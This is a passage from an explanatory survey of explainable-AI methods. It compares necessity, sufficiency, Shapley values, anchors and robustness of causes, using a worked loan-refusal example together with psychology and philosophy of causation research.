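The missed payment and the lack of a previous loan have equal Shapley scores because half of the people with each feature are refused, and either feature guarantees a refusal when combined with a low income. Pearl's probabilities differ for the two features because they also depend on what happens when the feature is removed. A missed payment is rarely necessary for a refusal, since most people who have missed one also have no previous loan.

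The 90% probability that being new to the bank was necessary for refusal describes refused new customers as a group, so it would be a mistake to apply it to this applicant. Once all three of her features are known, the probability of necessity is 1 for her income and 0 for each of the other two. The 90% would be useful to a manager who wants to know how many refusals of new customers would disappear if the bank stopped penalising them for being new.

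LEWIS, a system by Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), scores features with probabilities of this kind. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) reports that LEWIS calculates bounds on these probabilities, or exact values when enough is known about how the features affect each other. Galhotra and colleagues regard non-causal uses of "necessary" and "sufficient" in explanations as incorrect and misleading. Watson and colleagues reply that many ordinary uses of these words are not causal.

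### The preference for necessary causes

Miller's survey credits Lipton with the view that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. Its example is a species of beetle whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations. The temperature is supposed to be a better explanation than either mutation, even for someone who knows which mutation the beetle has. Low income plays the same role in the loan rule as temperature does here, so the applicant should hear about her income.

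However, Lipton's Difference Condition requires a difference from the foil, so it does not by itself favour necessary causes. If the other beetle lived at the same temperature and had neither mutation, the temperature would not explain the difference between them. Preferring temperature makes sense only when the other beetle lived at a different temperature, or when nobody has specified a comparison.

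It therefore seems best to choose the comparison first and then test for necessity. For example, if the applicant compares herself with the colleague who earns the same, the missed payment and the lack of a previous loan are together the necessary factor.

### How sufficient sets and change sets determine each other

Researchers in formal logic define both kinds of explanation without using probabilities. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set: fixing its features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, and no smaller part of it does. A contrastive explanation, in the sense introduced in the previous section, is a minimal change set. The applicant's refusal has two of each:

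| Explanation | Sets |
|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {L, M} and {L, N} |
| Minimal change sets | {L} and {M, N} |

Either row can be worked out from the other. A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every change set. Otherwise, we could change the prediction while keeping the sufficient set fixed. Conversely, any set that contains a feature from every change set is sufficient, because changing only the other features cannot change the prediction. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal sets that share a feature with every change set, and the same holds with the two kinds exchanged. For example, {L, M} shares L with {L} and M with {M, N}.

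Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2021), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, use this relationship to find all the explanations of a prediction. To find one change set, they start with every feature free to vary and fix the features one at a time, undoing a step if the prediction can no longer change. If we fix the applicant's low income first, the prediction can still change because the other two features are free. Fixing the missed payment as well would guarantee a refusal, so we leave it free, and we leave the lack of a previous loan free for the same reason. The features left free form the change set {M, N}. Starting with either of the other features would give {L}.

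To find everything, the algorithm keeps a list of the change sets found so far and repeatedly proposes a smallest set that hits them all. A solver then checks whether the proposal guarantees the prediction. For the loan, it might go as follows:

1. The list is empty, so the algorithm proposes the empty set. This guarantees nothing, and the algorithm finds the change set {L}.
2. It proposes {L}. A low income is not enough for a refusal, which leads to the change set {M, N}.
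3. It proposes {L, M}, which guarantees a refusal, and reports it as a sufficient set.
4. It proposes {L, N}, which also guarantees a refusal.
5. No other minimal set hits both change sets, so the list is complete.

These sets answer both of the applicant's questions exactly. They also distinguish this lender from the earlier one that refuses anyone who has a low income or both of the other problems. For that lender, the two rows of the table are swapped, although both lenders have the same Shapley scores with the all-absent baseline. However, the sets do not determine which explanation to give her, and they treat the missed payment and the lack of a previous loan alike. They are also hard to compute for large models, and a model with dozens of features can have too many sets to show anyone.

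### Shapley values as averages of sufficiency

Watson and colleagues connect these ideas to attribution scores. They define the sufficiency of a factor as the probability of the outcome among cases that have the factor, and they prove that the value function in the Shapley calculation, v(S), is a measure of sufficiency. This is because the average output of a model that outputs only 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1. In the loan example, v({L}) is therefore also the refusal rate among people with low incomes.

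A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which it increases the sufficiency of a set of other features. Watson and colleagues argue that people would learn more from the sufficient sets than from an average over sets, most of which don't matter. The loan example supports this because the sufficient sets {L, M} and {L, N} are easier to interpret than the Shapley values 0.47, 0.06 and 0.06.

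Their method, LENS, searches for the smallest sets whose sufficiency reaches a threshold the user chooses. With the population as the comparison and a threshold of 0.9, it would return {L, M} and {L, N} for this applicant. With a threshold of 0.8, it would return low income alone. This explanation is shorter but omits the fact that the bank accepts 18% of people with low incomes.

LENS also reports necessity, which it defines as the share of cases with the outcome that have the factor. All refused applicants have low incomes, 98% are new to the bank and 12% have missed a payment. This definition differs from Pearl's. Every refused applicant is also an adult, so if the model ignored age, being an adult would still count as fully necessary under LENS's definition, while its necessity under Pearl's would be 0. LENS avoids citing such features by choosing minimal sufficient sets first and calculating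 necessity only for those.

In tests on German credit data and on emails, LENS found sets of features that were more sufficient than SHAP's highest-ranked features at every size from one to nine. This is nearly guaranteed, because LENS searches for the most sufficient set of each size and SHAP does not. But the result does show that the three features with the highest scores are not always the best three to cite together.

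In one example, a classifier wrongly rated the review "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were jointly sufficient for the positive rating. Each was also individually necessary, because replacing any one of them with the neutral word "plate" would reverse the rating. Necessity and sufficiency explanations would therefore identify the same three words, so someone trying to fix the classifier would not have to choose between them.

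LENS has to consider every combination of features, which is impractical for a photograph or a long document. Watson and colleagues reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line, and argue that people could not follow an explanation with many more parts anyway.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) relaxes both requirements and combines them. A set of features is nearly sufficient if fixing it keeps the model's average output close to the actual output. It is nearly necessary if averaging over its possible values, with the other features fixed, brings the output close to the population average. Low income scores well on both measures. Fixing it gives an average output of 0.82, against an actual output of 1, and averaging over it gives 0.50, against a population average of 0.41.

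The missed payment and the lack of a previous loan score poorly as a pair because averaging over them leaves the output at 0.82. Most people with low incomes have at least one of the two problems. Yet the refusal would have been reversed if the applicant had had neither. A method that removes features by averaging can therefore miss a change that would have flipped the decision, particularly if the change would have made the applicant unusual.

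### When one feature affects another

The features in the loan example affect only the decision, not each other. Beckers shows how much this simplifies matters. In his own loan example, savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit, and the bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. People with savings above a million also rent a safety deposit box.

Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a method that looks only at past applicants could report the box as a sufficient explanation. Telling applicants to rent one would be bad advice. Savings of 45,001, however, guarantee a loan at any income.

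Now consider an applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000. This gives her savings of 40,000, which is enough for the loan. If the bank tells her that her income and deposit are sufficient, she may conclude that she can spend 20,000 of her savings, and the bank will then refuse her. Beckers distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency to prevent this:

- Weak sufficiency guarantees the outcome if nobody interferes with the other variables.
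- Direct sufficiency guarantees it whatever anyone does to the other variables.
- Strong sufficiency guarantees it as long as people leave certain named variables alone.

The income and deposit are only weakly sufficient unless the explanation adds that she must leave her savings alone.

Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. If her savings stayed fixed, she would need an income of just over 100,000 to be accepted. If a higher income also increased her savings, she would need just over 85,000. Both answers are correct, and the applicant needs to know which assumption hers depends on.

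Beckers defines an actual cause as a part of a good sufficient explanation, where giving that part a different value would not have improved the explanation. This excludes some odd cases, such as a fire that sets off the sprinklers, which put it out and save the building. Given working sprinklers, the fire was sufficient for the building to survive, but having no fire would have been a better guarantee, so the fire was not a cause of its survival.

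He then proves that most of these distinctions disappear when no feature causes another. The three kinds of sufficiency become equivalent, as do the different kinds of counterfactual dependence, and every feature in a minimal sufficient set is an actual cause. The assumption suits explanations of what a model does with a given input, because an explainer can set each feature separately, but it suits advice about what to change poorly, because applicants cannot raise their income and keep everything else the same.

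### Are the highest-ranked features necessary or sufficient?

Mothilal and colleagues tested on real data whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient. They used three datasets, Adult-Income and LendingClub loans with eight features each and German-Credit with 20. For 200 random test cases from each dataset, they took the three highest-scoring features and used two programs to look for counterfactuals.

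To measure necessity, they let a program change only one of these features and recorded how often it found a counterfactual. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let the program change everything else, and recorded how much less often it found one. If the feature guaranteed the prediction, the program would never find a counterfactual.

On German-Credit, none of the top three features was necessary more than 50% of the time, and the figure was often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always produced a counterfactual. Sufficiency was close to zero on both German-Credit and Adult-Income. The clearest exception was LendingClub's loan grade, which the company assigns to measure how likely someone is to repay. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases, and changing it almost always produced a counterfactual when the researchers asked for just one. But its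 sufficiency was below 20% with DiCE, the program designed to find varied counterfactuals.

The low sufficiency of single features is only weak evidence against LIME and SHAP, because one feature will rarely guarantee a prediction when the model combines 20 of them. In the loan example, low income deserves its high score even though no single feature is sufficient. But when Mothilal and colleagues held all of the top three features fixed at once, sufficiency remained low. Someone who reads a list of three important features as the reason for a decision would therefore usually be wrong to think that those features guaranteed it.

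The necessity figures call for more caution because they depend on the program that generates the counterfactuals and on how many it must find. The researchers asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per case. The grade feature in LendingClub has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six counterfactuals, however heavily the model relies on it. The comparison with the features outside the top three is also uneven, since on German-Credit it sets one feature against 17.

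Measuring sufficiency has a related problem. The second program, based on a method by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, restarts its search from random points. On LendingClub, it often failed to find several different counterfactuals, which made the fixed feature look more sufficient than it was. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of program affects the results.

Features with higher scores were generally more necessary than features with lower scores, but a high rank does not mean that changing the feature will change the outcome.

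Mothilal and colleagues also propose scoring a feature by how often it changes across a set of counterfactuals. On German-Credit, using DiCE, the two features that ranked top in 98% of cases were ranked 13th and 18th on average by LIME. On hospital data with more than 200 features, an analyst could draw three quite different conclusions about the same model, because this score ranked triage information first, LIME ranked patients' main complaints first, and SHAP ranked demographic features first.

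The new score also loses information. Either of two minimal changes would get the loan applicant accepted, one to her income and the other to both remaining features. If a program returned both counterfactuals, each feature would change in one of them and score 0.5, even though only income can change the decision by itself.

In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) measure necessity and sufficiency without searching for counterfactuals. For necessity, they vary one feature directly and count how often the prediction changes. For sufficiency, they copy the feature's value into cases with the opposite prediction and count how many switch, which is close to Pearl's definition. They developed this for data on possible oil and gas sites with 35 attributes and only a few hundred examples, where searching for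 realistic counterfactuals is slow and unreliable. They too found that features ranked higher by LIME or SHAP were sometimes less necessary or less sufficient than features ranked lower. Varying a feature directly is simpler than searching for counterfactuals, but it can produce sites that could not exist.

### Scores for features that played no part

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a more fundamental criticism in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise. Because of the link between sufficient sets and change sets, an irrelevant feature also belongs to no minimal change set. They found that exact Shapley values could be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones, and could rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values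 for Explainability* later proved that functions with these problems exist for any number of yes-or-no features.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two yes-or-no features. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ is 1 and −1/2 when x₂ is 0. For the input with both features equal to 1, the output is 1 because of x₁, and x₂ makes no difference. With all four inputs equally likely, the values are:

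| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, and learning it second lowers the average by 0.25, so x₁ gets a score of 0. Learning x₂ first raises the average by 0.5, and learning it second changes nothing, so x₂ gets 0.25. All the credit goes to x₂, even though x₁ alone determined the output.

Defenders of SHAP could reply that the scores still correctly divide the gap between 1 and 0.75, and that a nonzero score for an irrelevant feature can be reasonable. Suppose another loan applicant has a low income and a missed payment, but has borrowed from the bank before. Her previous loan is irrelevant, since she would be refused with or without it. With the population as the baseline, SHAP gives it a score of −0.24. That is sensible if the score means that having a previous loan usually counts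 in an applicant's favour, but misleading if she takes it to mean that her previous loan helped her.

The dispute is therefore partly about the meaning of "important". But the scores in the two-feature example are hard to defend under any meaning a user is likely to have in mind. Anyone who checked the features with the largest scores first would start in the wrong place. It is less clear how often this happens with real models. Huang and Marques-Silva say the problems are not at all uncommon, but their analysis assumes that features are yes-or-no and that every input is equally likely.

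In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the same group attributes the flaws entirely to the value function and proposes replacing it with one that equals 1 if a set of features is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. The rest of the Shapley calculation stays the same. An irrelevant feature cannot turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it always scores 0. In the two-feature example, x₁ now scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For the applicant with a previous loan, her income and missed payment score 0.5 each and the loan scores 0.

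Not every new value function avoids the original problems. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) considers several, including one that records only whether the prediction stays the same and then averages as before. This produces a yes-or-no classifier, so the problems can return.

For the original applicant, the repaired scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These equal the Shapley scores with the all-absent baseline because the loan rule never refuses someone for lacking a problem, so any set of features that produces a refusal when everything else is absent is sufficient whatever the other features are. The second lender described earlier gets the same three scores, so the applicant still cannot learn from them what would flip the decision.

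Huang and Marques-Silva argue that scores that respect relevance probably cannot be computed efficiently, even for some types of model whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly.

### Sufficient and necessary pixels

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) applies these definitions to photographs, where checking every combination of pixels is impossible. A sufficient set of pixels keeps the original label when the rest of the image is blanked out, much like a pertinent positive. A necessary set changes the label when it alone is blanked out, and a "complete" set is both sufficient and necessary.

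They also show why a blank background can mislead. In a photograph of a ladybug, a small set of pixels was enough for a standard network to predict "ladybug" when the rest of the image was blank. When the researchers uncovered a few more pixels, the prediction changed to "eft", a young newt, although the network labelled the whole photograph correctly. The first set was sufficient only with the blank background. Kelly and Chockler prove that if a set has to be sufficient for every possible value of the other pixels, their definition becomes equivalent to the abductive explanations used in logic.

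Their algorithm first ranks pixels by their estimated influence on the label. It then adds pixels in that order to a blank image and removes them from the original, until the network gives the first image that label and no longer gives it to the second. This took about six seconds per image for two of the three networks they tested. The algorithm is approximate, so the pixel sets it finds are not guaranteed to be minimal.

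The sets of pixels sufficient for the network's label averaged about 4% of the image with the researchers' own pixel ranking and 14% with LIME's. Sets that also reproduced the network's original confidence averaged 53% and 54%, respectively. A patch can therefore be enough to produce the label but leave out much of what made the network confident.

The label a network gives after a complete set is removed can also be informative. One network labeled a photograph a colobus monkey, but after the pixels responsible for that label were removed, it labeled the photograph a guenon, another kind of monkey. The removed pixels covered the muzzle, so the network was apparently using the muzzle to tell the two apart. This resembles a contrastive explanation, except that the network supplies the foil.

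### Regions that are both sufficient and necessary

Most of these methods explain one prediction at a time. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a region of inputs that produce a certain kind of output, while inputs outside it do not. A region's score is the probability that a case drawn from inside it has the output and a case drawn from outside it does not.

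| Region in the loan example | Refused inside | Accepted outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Low income and a missed payment | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Low income and no previous loan | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The last two regions are equally sufficient, but the middle one leaves out most of the people the bank refuses, because few people have missed a payment. "Low income and new to the bank" is therefore the best short description of the lender's policy. It may not be the best explanation for an applicant who has also missed a payment, since it describes how the bank treats applicants in general.

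Chen and colleagues' method, SNRE, searches for regions with curved boundaries and can also adjust the range of outputs it explains. On four datasets its scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, compared with 0.25 to 0.51 for LENS and 0.35 to 0.68 for LEWIS. LENS and LEWIS were not designed to produce regions, so the researchers had to convert the selected features into ranges of values, which may partly explain the low scores. Rule-learning methods are a fairer comparison, and SNRE beat the best of them on each dataset by 0.02 to 0.10. Its curved boundaries may also be harder to explain to an applicant than a rule with two conditions.

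## Robust causes: explanations that hold when other conditions change

A cause can be necessary for an outcome and still produce it only because many other conditions happened to hold. Philosophers and psychologists call a cause robust, stable or insensitive if its link to the outcome would hold even if those conditions changed. Robustness in this sense is a property of a causal claim and comes in degrees.

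### A letter, a gunshot and a stumble

The philosopher David Lewis imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The rival who would have got the job goes elsewhere, and both marry people they would not otherwise have met. One of their descendants, who would not have existed without the letter, eventually dies. That death depends on the letter, just as a victim's death depends on a shot fired at point-blank range, but it would be odd to say the letter caused it.

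Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, attributes the difference to how easily each causal link could have failed to hold. If the dead person's great-grandfather had left the bar a little earlier, he would not have met the great-grandmother, and the letter would not have led to this death. A shot through the heart would fail to kill only in very unusual circumstances, such as in a hospital where a leading surgeon was ready to implant an artificial heart.

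Every audience laughed when Woodward told them that the letter caused the death. This could be because people normally compare a death with survival, not with never having existed. But that doesn't explain why it also sounds odd to say that the letter caused the person's birth.

A causal claim usually involves two conditionals: the outcome would occur with the cause, and it would not occur without it. Woodward considers how widely each would hold if background conditions changed, and gives the first much more weight. In Lewis's example, the first could easily fail if conditions changed, but the second would hold widely because in most scenarios without the letter this person never exists. Calling the letter a cause still sounds wrong, which suggests that people care mainly about the first conditional.

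Some changes in conditions matter more than others. Woodward thinks we give little weight to far-fetched changes, and less to adding something new than to removing something that was there. For example, we don't call a thrown rock a fragile cause of a broken bottle just because someone might have put up a steel barrier. Which changes matter also depends on the subject. Economists want their generalisations to survive a change in relative costs, but don't mind if brain surgery would disrupt them. Judgments of robustness therefore depend partly on people's interests, but Woodward argues that once we have specified the changes, whether the link would survive them is a matter of fact. With a classifier, anyone who can run the model can test whether it does.

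Robust causes are useful because they give people control. A poisoner who knows nothing about the victim's diet or health would do better with a poison that works in almost any circumstances than with a deadlier one that works only in special circumstances.

In *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, Lombrozo (2010) illustrates robustness with an example adapted from William James. Romeo wants to reach Juliet, and if a wall stood between them, he would climb it, so his intention is a robust cause of his reaching her. If he instead trips and stumbles into her, the stumble is a fragile cause, because he could easily have fallen into someone else.

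Lombrozo used this idea to interpret an experiment with 64 people. In one of its stories, Alice throws a juggling ball that hits a stereo's "on" button, while Carol steps on the power cord, which stops Bob from unplugging the stereo. The music would not have started without both women's actions. Participants rated the two women about equally as causes when both acted on purpose, but rated Alice as more of a cause when both acted by accident. Lombrozo suggests that people prefer causes whose effects they can count on in other situations, and that both intentions and direct physical contact make a cause more dependable. The experiment didn't vary dependability, so this evidence is indirect.

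### Experiments on stable and unstable causes

Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, tested the preference by varying how stable a cause was while keeping its average strength about the same. In the first of three experiments, 182 people played a scientist on a fictional planet. They learned, for example, that eating yona plants made sore antennas about 40 percentage points more common among lizard-like animals called zelmos. They then saw results from a larger trial in which half the zelmos drank salty water and half drank fresh water.

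| Version | Effect with salty water | Effect with fresh water |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 36 points | 38 points |
| Unstable | 83 points | 1 point |

Participants agreed less with claims such as "eating yonas causes their antennas to become sore" when the relationship was unstable than when it was stable, even though the unstable relationship had a slightly larger average effect. The difference in agreement was large (a partial η² of 0.48, where statisticians conventionally call 0.14 large). It appeared both for claims about zelmos in general and for claims about one zelmo, whether they used "cause" or "because".

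The unstable relationship also applied to only half of the animals, which might have been the real reason for the lower ratings. The second experiment, with 393 people, therefore set the share of animals living in the favourable condition at 30%, 50% or 70%. Participants still preferred stable causes (partial η² of 0.17), and the share made no reliable difference.

In the third experiment, 201 people read about a realistic but invented trial in which taking folate for a year doubled average bone density. In one version, folate worked equally well for people with either variant of a gene. In the other, it worked only for people with one variant, which half the population had. Participants agreed more strongly that folate increases bone density when it worked for both variants (by 0.51 standard deviations), and were more willing to consider taking it themselves (by 0.42). They were not significantly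 more interested in a free brochure or in joining a trial.

The question about taking folate helps rule out the possibility that participants were only penalising a speaker for leaving out a relevant fact. Vasilyeva and colleagues also argue that people see stable causes as better guides to action even when the expected benefit is the same. This claim is less certain, because a cautious person could reasonably prefer a sure, moderate improvement to an even chance of a larger one. The researchers excluded 119 people, more than a third of the participants, for failing memory checks.

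The preference for stable causes may develop during childhood. In *It Depends*, Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues studied 141 children aged four to seven and found that their reliance on such causes changed with age.

In all three adult experiments, participants judged a claim about one cause, whereas someone explaining a loan refusal has to choose which of several causes to mention. The results make it plausible that people would choose the most robust cause, but do not show it.

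### Does the outcome survive, or the dependence?

A cause may be called robust because the outcome would still occur if other conditions changed, or because the outcome would still depend on the cause if they changed. These two meanings are easy to confuse, and they give different answers for the refused loan applicant.

Suppose we set one of her features and let the other two vary as they do in the population:

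| Feature | Refused with the feature | Accepted without it | Decision depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Missed payment | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| No previous loan | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The first column of numbers gives robustness on the first reading, and the last column gives it on the second. The missed payment decides the outcome only for low-income people who have borrowed from the bank before, so its figure is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. The lack of a previous loan decides it for low-income people who have not missed a payment, so its figure is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Low income is the most robust feature on both readings, but only the second gives the other two features different values.

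Woodward mainly holds the first reading. He treats his second conditional, which corresponds to the middle column, as secondary, so here it would break the tie in favour of the lack of a previous loan. Thomas Icard and Joshua Knobe also use the first reading in their measure of "robust sufficiency", the probability of the outcome when someone brings about the cause. Lombrozo holds the second reading, since Romeo's success still depends on his intention when the wall is in his way.

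Vasilyeva and colleagues also hold the second reading, and object that Icard and Knobe measure a cause's average strength instead of its stability. The same objection applies to the last column of the table, which for this rule equals the refusal rate with the feature minus the refusal rate without it. That difference is a standard measure of average strength, and Vasilyeva and colleagues deliberately held it fixed. Their participants seemed to care about how many circumstances a cause worked in, not how common those circumstances were. By that count, low income decides the outcome in three of the four combinations of the other features, while the missed payment and the lack of a previous loan each decide it in one. The lack of a previous loan would then lose its advantage over the missed payment.

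A more serious weakness of the first reading is that it can give a high score to a feature that the model ignores. The bank refuses 41% of the population, so hair colour, for example, would score 0.41 on the first reading and 0 on the second. The first reading is therefore safe only for features that we already know to be causes, which is how Woodward uses it.

The middle column is the most useful one for someone who wants a loan, because it shows how reliably each change leads to acceptance. A higher income always works, and fixing a missed payment is the least reliable change. This applies Woodward's point about control to the outcome the applicant wants.

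### Rules that nearly guarantee a prediction

Algorithms have mostly adopted the first reading. In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had earlier introduced LIME, proposed a method called anchors. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies and that keeps the model's prediction the same with high probability when everything else about the input varies. If f is the model, x the input and z an altered copy of it, then a rule A is an anchor if

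P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold such as 0.95. This probability is the rule's precision. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the most promising candidates and tests them on altered copies until it is confident that one has reached the threshold. Among the anchors it finds, it prefers the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of cases the rule applies to.

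"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" gives the example of a classifier that rates "This movie is not bad" as positive. The anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad", so it applies to sentences that contain both. LIME gives "not" a positive score in this sentence and a negative one in "This movie is not very good", but a reader can't tell from either score where else it would apply.

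In the loan example, copies are drawn from the population and the precision threshold is 0.95. Both "low income and a missed payment" and "low income and no previous loan" are anchors, each with a precision of 1. The method would choose the second because it covers 40% of the population, while the first covers 5%. Selecting anchors by coverage therefore favours common features over rare ones.

Researchers in formal logic have developed a similar idea by relaxing their definition of a sufficient set. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) accepts a set of features if at least a proportion T of all possible inputs with the same values for those features get the same prediction. This definition weights every possible input equally, whereas LENS, described in the previous section, uses the population the user supplies. With equal weights, low income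 would score 0.75 instead of 0.82, so it would fail a threshold of 0.8 that it passes with the population shares.

Their worked example is a small decision tree with three features. Fixing all three guarantees the prediction, and no smaller set does. With T set at 0.7, the third feature is enough by itself:

| Features fixed | Share with the same prediction |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| First and third | 0.80 |
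| First and second | 0.75 |
| Second and third | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.70 |
| First | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.56 |

The smallest set is hard to find because the usual shortcut of removing one feature at a time can miss it. If a search removes the third feature first, the first and second remain. Removing either would take the share below 0.7, so the search returns both, even though the third alone would be enough.

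Fixing more features can also make a prediction less certain, whereas a strict guarantee would still hold. Suppose a bank refuses 82% of people with low incomes, but only 10% of those who have also borrowed from it before. For an applicant with both features, "low income" would pass a threshold of 0.8, but "low income and a previous loan" would fail it. A full search therefore has to examine every subset.

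Izza and colleagues settle for sets from which no single feature can be removed. They cite earlier tests on decision trees in which 99.8% of such sets had no smaller qualifying subset. On a type of neural network with very simple weights, their explanations were between a third and two thirds shorter than ones with a strict guarantee.

### Limiting how far the input can change

Another way to relax the guarantee is to require it only for inputs close to the original. This is nearer to Woodward's view that small departures from the actual case matter most. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses explanations of this kind. A set of features is sufficient within distance ε if fixing their values preserves the prediction for every input within ε of the original.

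For the loan applicant, distance can be the number of features that change. If at most one feature can change (distance 1), her low income is a sufficient explanation for the refusal by itself, because she would still have either the missed payment or the lack of a previous loan. If two can change (distance 2), she could have neither, so a sufficient explanation must include one of them as well as her income.

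In the paper's example, a model takes three numbers and outputs 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. The input is (1, 1, 1). If there is no limit on how far the features can change, all three must be fixed to guarantee the output, since a large enough x₂ or x₃ would change it. If the changes can add up to at most 1, fixing x₁ alone is sufficient, because x₂ + x₃ cannot exceed 3 and 4x₁ stays at 4.

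This definition connects explanations with adversarial examples, which Izza and Marques-Silva define as inputs within distance ε of the original that get a different prediction. The features that differ between an adversarial example and the original contain a minimal change set, and every change set within ε gives an adversarial example. If there are no adversarial examples, the model gives the same prediction everywhere within ε, and the empty set is sufficient. The relationship between sufficient sets and change sets from the previous section still holds, as long as both use the same distance.

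The practical benefit is speed, because an explainer can use the efficient tools engineers have built for finding adversarial examples in neural networks. It fixes some of the features and checks whether an adversarial example remains. Izza and Marques-Silva reduce the number of checks needed in sequence by using a binary search to find the feature that determines whether one remains.

The term "adversarial" can mislead here, because a different prediction for a nearby input isn't always a mistake. If the bank accepts someone just like the applicant but with a slightly higher income, the model may be working as intended. The explanation also depends on how one measures distance between inputs. For a loan application, someone has to decide whether an extra $1,000 of income is a bigger change than an extra year of age.

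### Other meanings of "robust explanation"

Researchers also call an explanation robust if it barely changes when the input changes slightly. This kind of robustness is a property of the explanation method's output, not of the cause it cites. Suppose the loan applicant clears up her missed payment. The bank still refuses her, but with the all-absent baseline, the Shapley score for her lack of a previous loan rises from 0.17 to 0.50, and the score for low income falls from 0.67 to 0.50. The scores are not robust in this sense, but they should change, because having no previous loan is now necessary for the refusal. Stability is a reasonable requirement when the change to the input is trivial and the model treats both inputs in the same way, but otherwise an explanation that stays the same could be wrong for the new input.

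A counterfactual explanation is robust in another sense if its advice still works after the developers retrain the model. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that a higher income would get her the loan. While she looks for a better job, the bank switches to the second lender's rule, which refuses anyone with a low income or with both of the other problems. A higher income is no longer enough, because she still has the other two problems. Both versions of the model would have accepted her if she had also cleared up the missed payment, so robust advice would have to include both changes.

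### Robust, short or informative

An explanation of a prediction usually has to be longer to be robust. For example, if applicants with a low income are likely to be refused a loan, and those who also have no previous loan with the lender are certain to be refused, the more robust explanation includes both conditions.

The longer explanation applies to fewer people, but that does not necessarily make it less robust. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, separate two virtues that philosophers had treated as one. Breadth is the range of circumstances in which a generalisation holds. Guidance is how well it helps people judge whether the relationship will hold in a particular case. "For zelmos who drink salty water, eating yonas causes sore antennas" has no more breadth than "Eating yonas causes sore antennas", but it gives better guidance. A refused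 applicant probably needs guidance more than breadth, since she wants to know whether the explanation would still apply if her circumstances changed.

An explanation can also become more robust by becoming vaguer. Woodward notes that the link between a rock hitting a bottle and the bottle breaking is less sensitive than the link between a particular throw and the exact way the bottle breaks. "You did not meet our lending criteria" is robust because everyone it applies to is refused, but the applicant learns nothing new from it. Anchors have a similar problem when most decisions are the same. If a bank refused 96% of all applicants, a rule with no conditions would pass a threshold of 0.95, so the explanation of every refusal would be empty.

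Even a specific and highly robust cause, such as the applicant's low income, can fail to answer a question that compares her with the colleague on the same pay. As with necessity, it makes sense to choose the comparison first and then measure robustness while holding fixed whatever the two people share. With income held low, the missed payment and the lack of a previous loan each guarantee a refusal, so they tie on the first reading. On the second reading, the lack of a previous loan decides the outcome in 90% of cases and the missed payment in 20%, which would favour telling her that she is new to the bank.

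## Abnormal conditions: citing what is unusual

A loan officer might well explain the refusal by the missed payment instead, because people often explain an event by citing whatever was unusual. Only one person in ten has missed a payment, while four in five are new to the bank. Psychologists call a factor an abnormal condition if it contributed to the event and departs from what is usual or from what a rule leads people to expect. But experiments suggest that people do not always prefer the unusual cause, and the loan refusal may be one of the exceptions.

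### Causes and mere conditions

The idea comes from law, where courts have to say what caused a fire or a death even though countless conditions contributed to it. In 1959 the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that judges and ordinary speakers separate causes from mere conditions partly by what is normal. When a dropped cigarette starts a house fire, people call the cigarette the cause and oxygen a mere condition, because every house contains oxygen. But if a factory keeps oxygen out of a manufacturing process and some leaks in, people will call the oxygen the cause of the fire that follows, even though the chemistry of burning is the same.

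Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, turned this observation into a psychological theory, the abnormal conditions focus model. In their account, a good explanation cites a factor without which the event would not have happened (the counterfactual test) and which sets the case apart from normal ones (the contrastive test).

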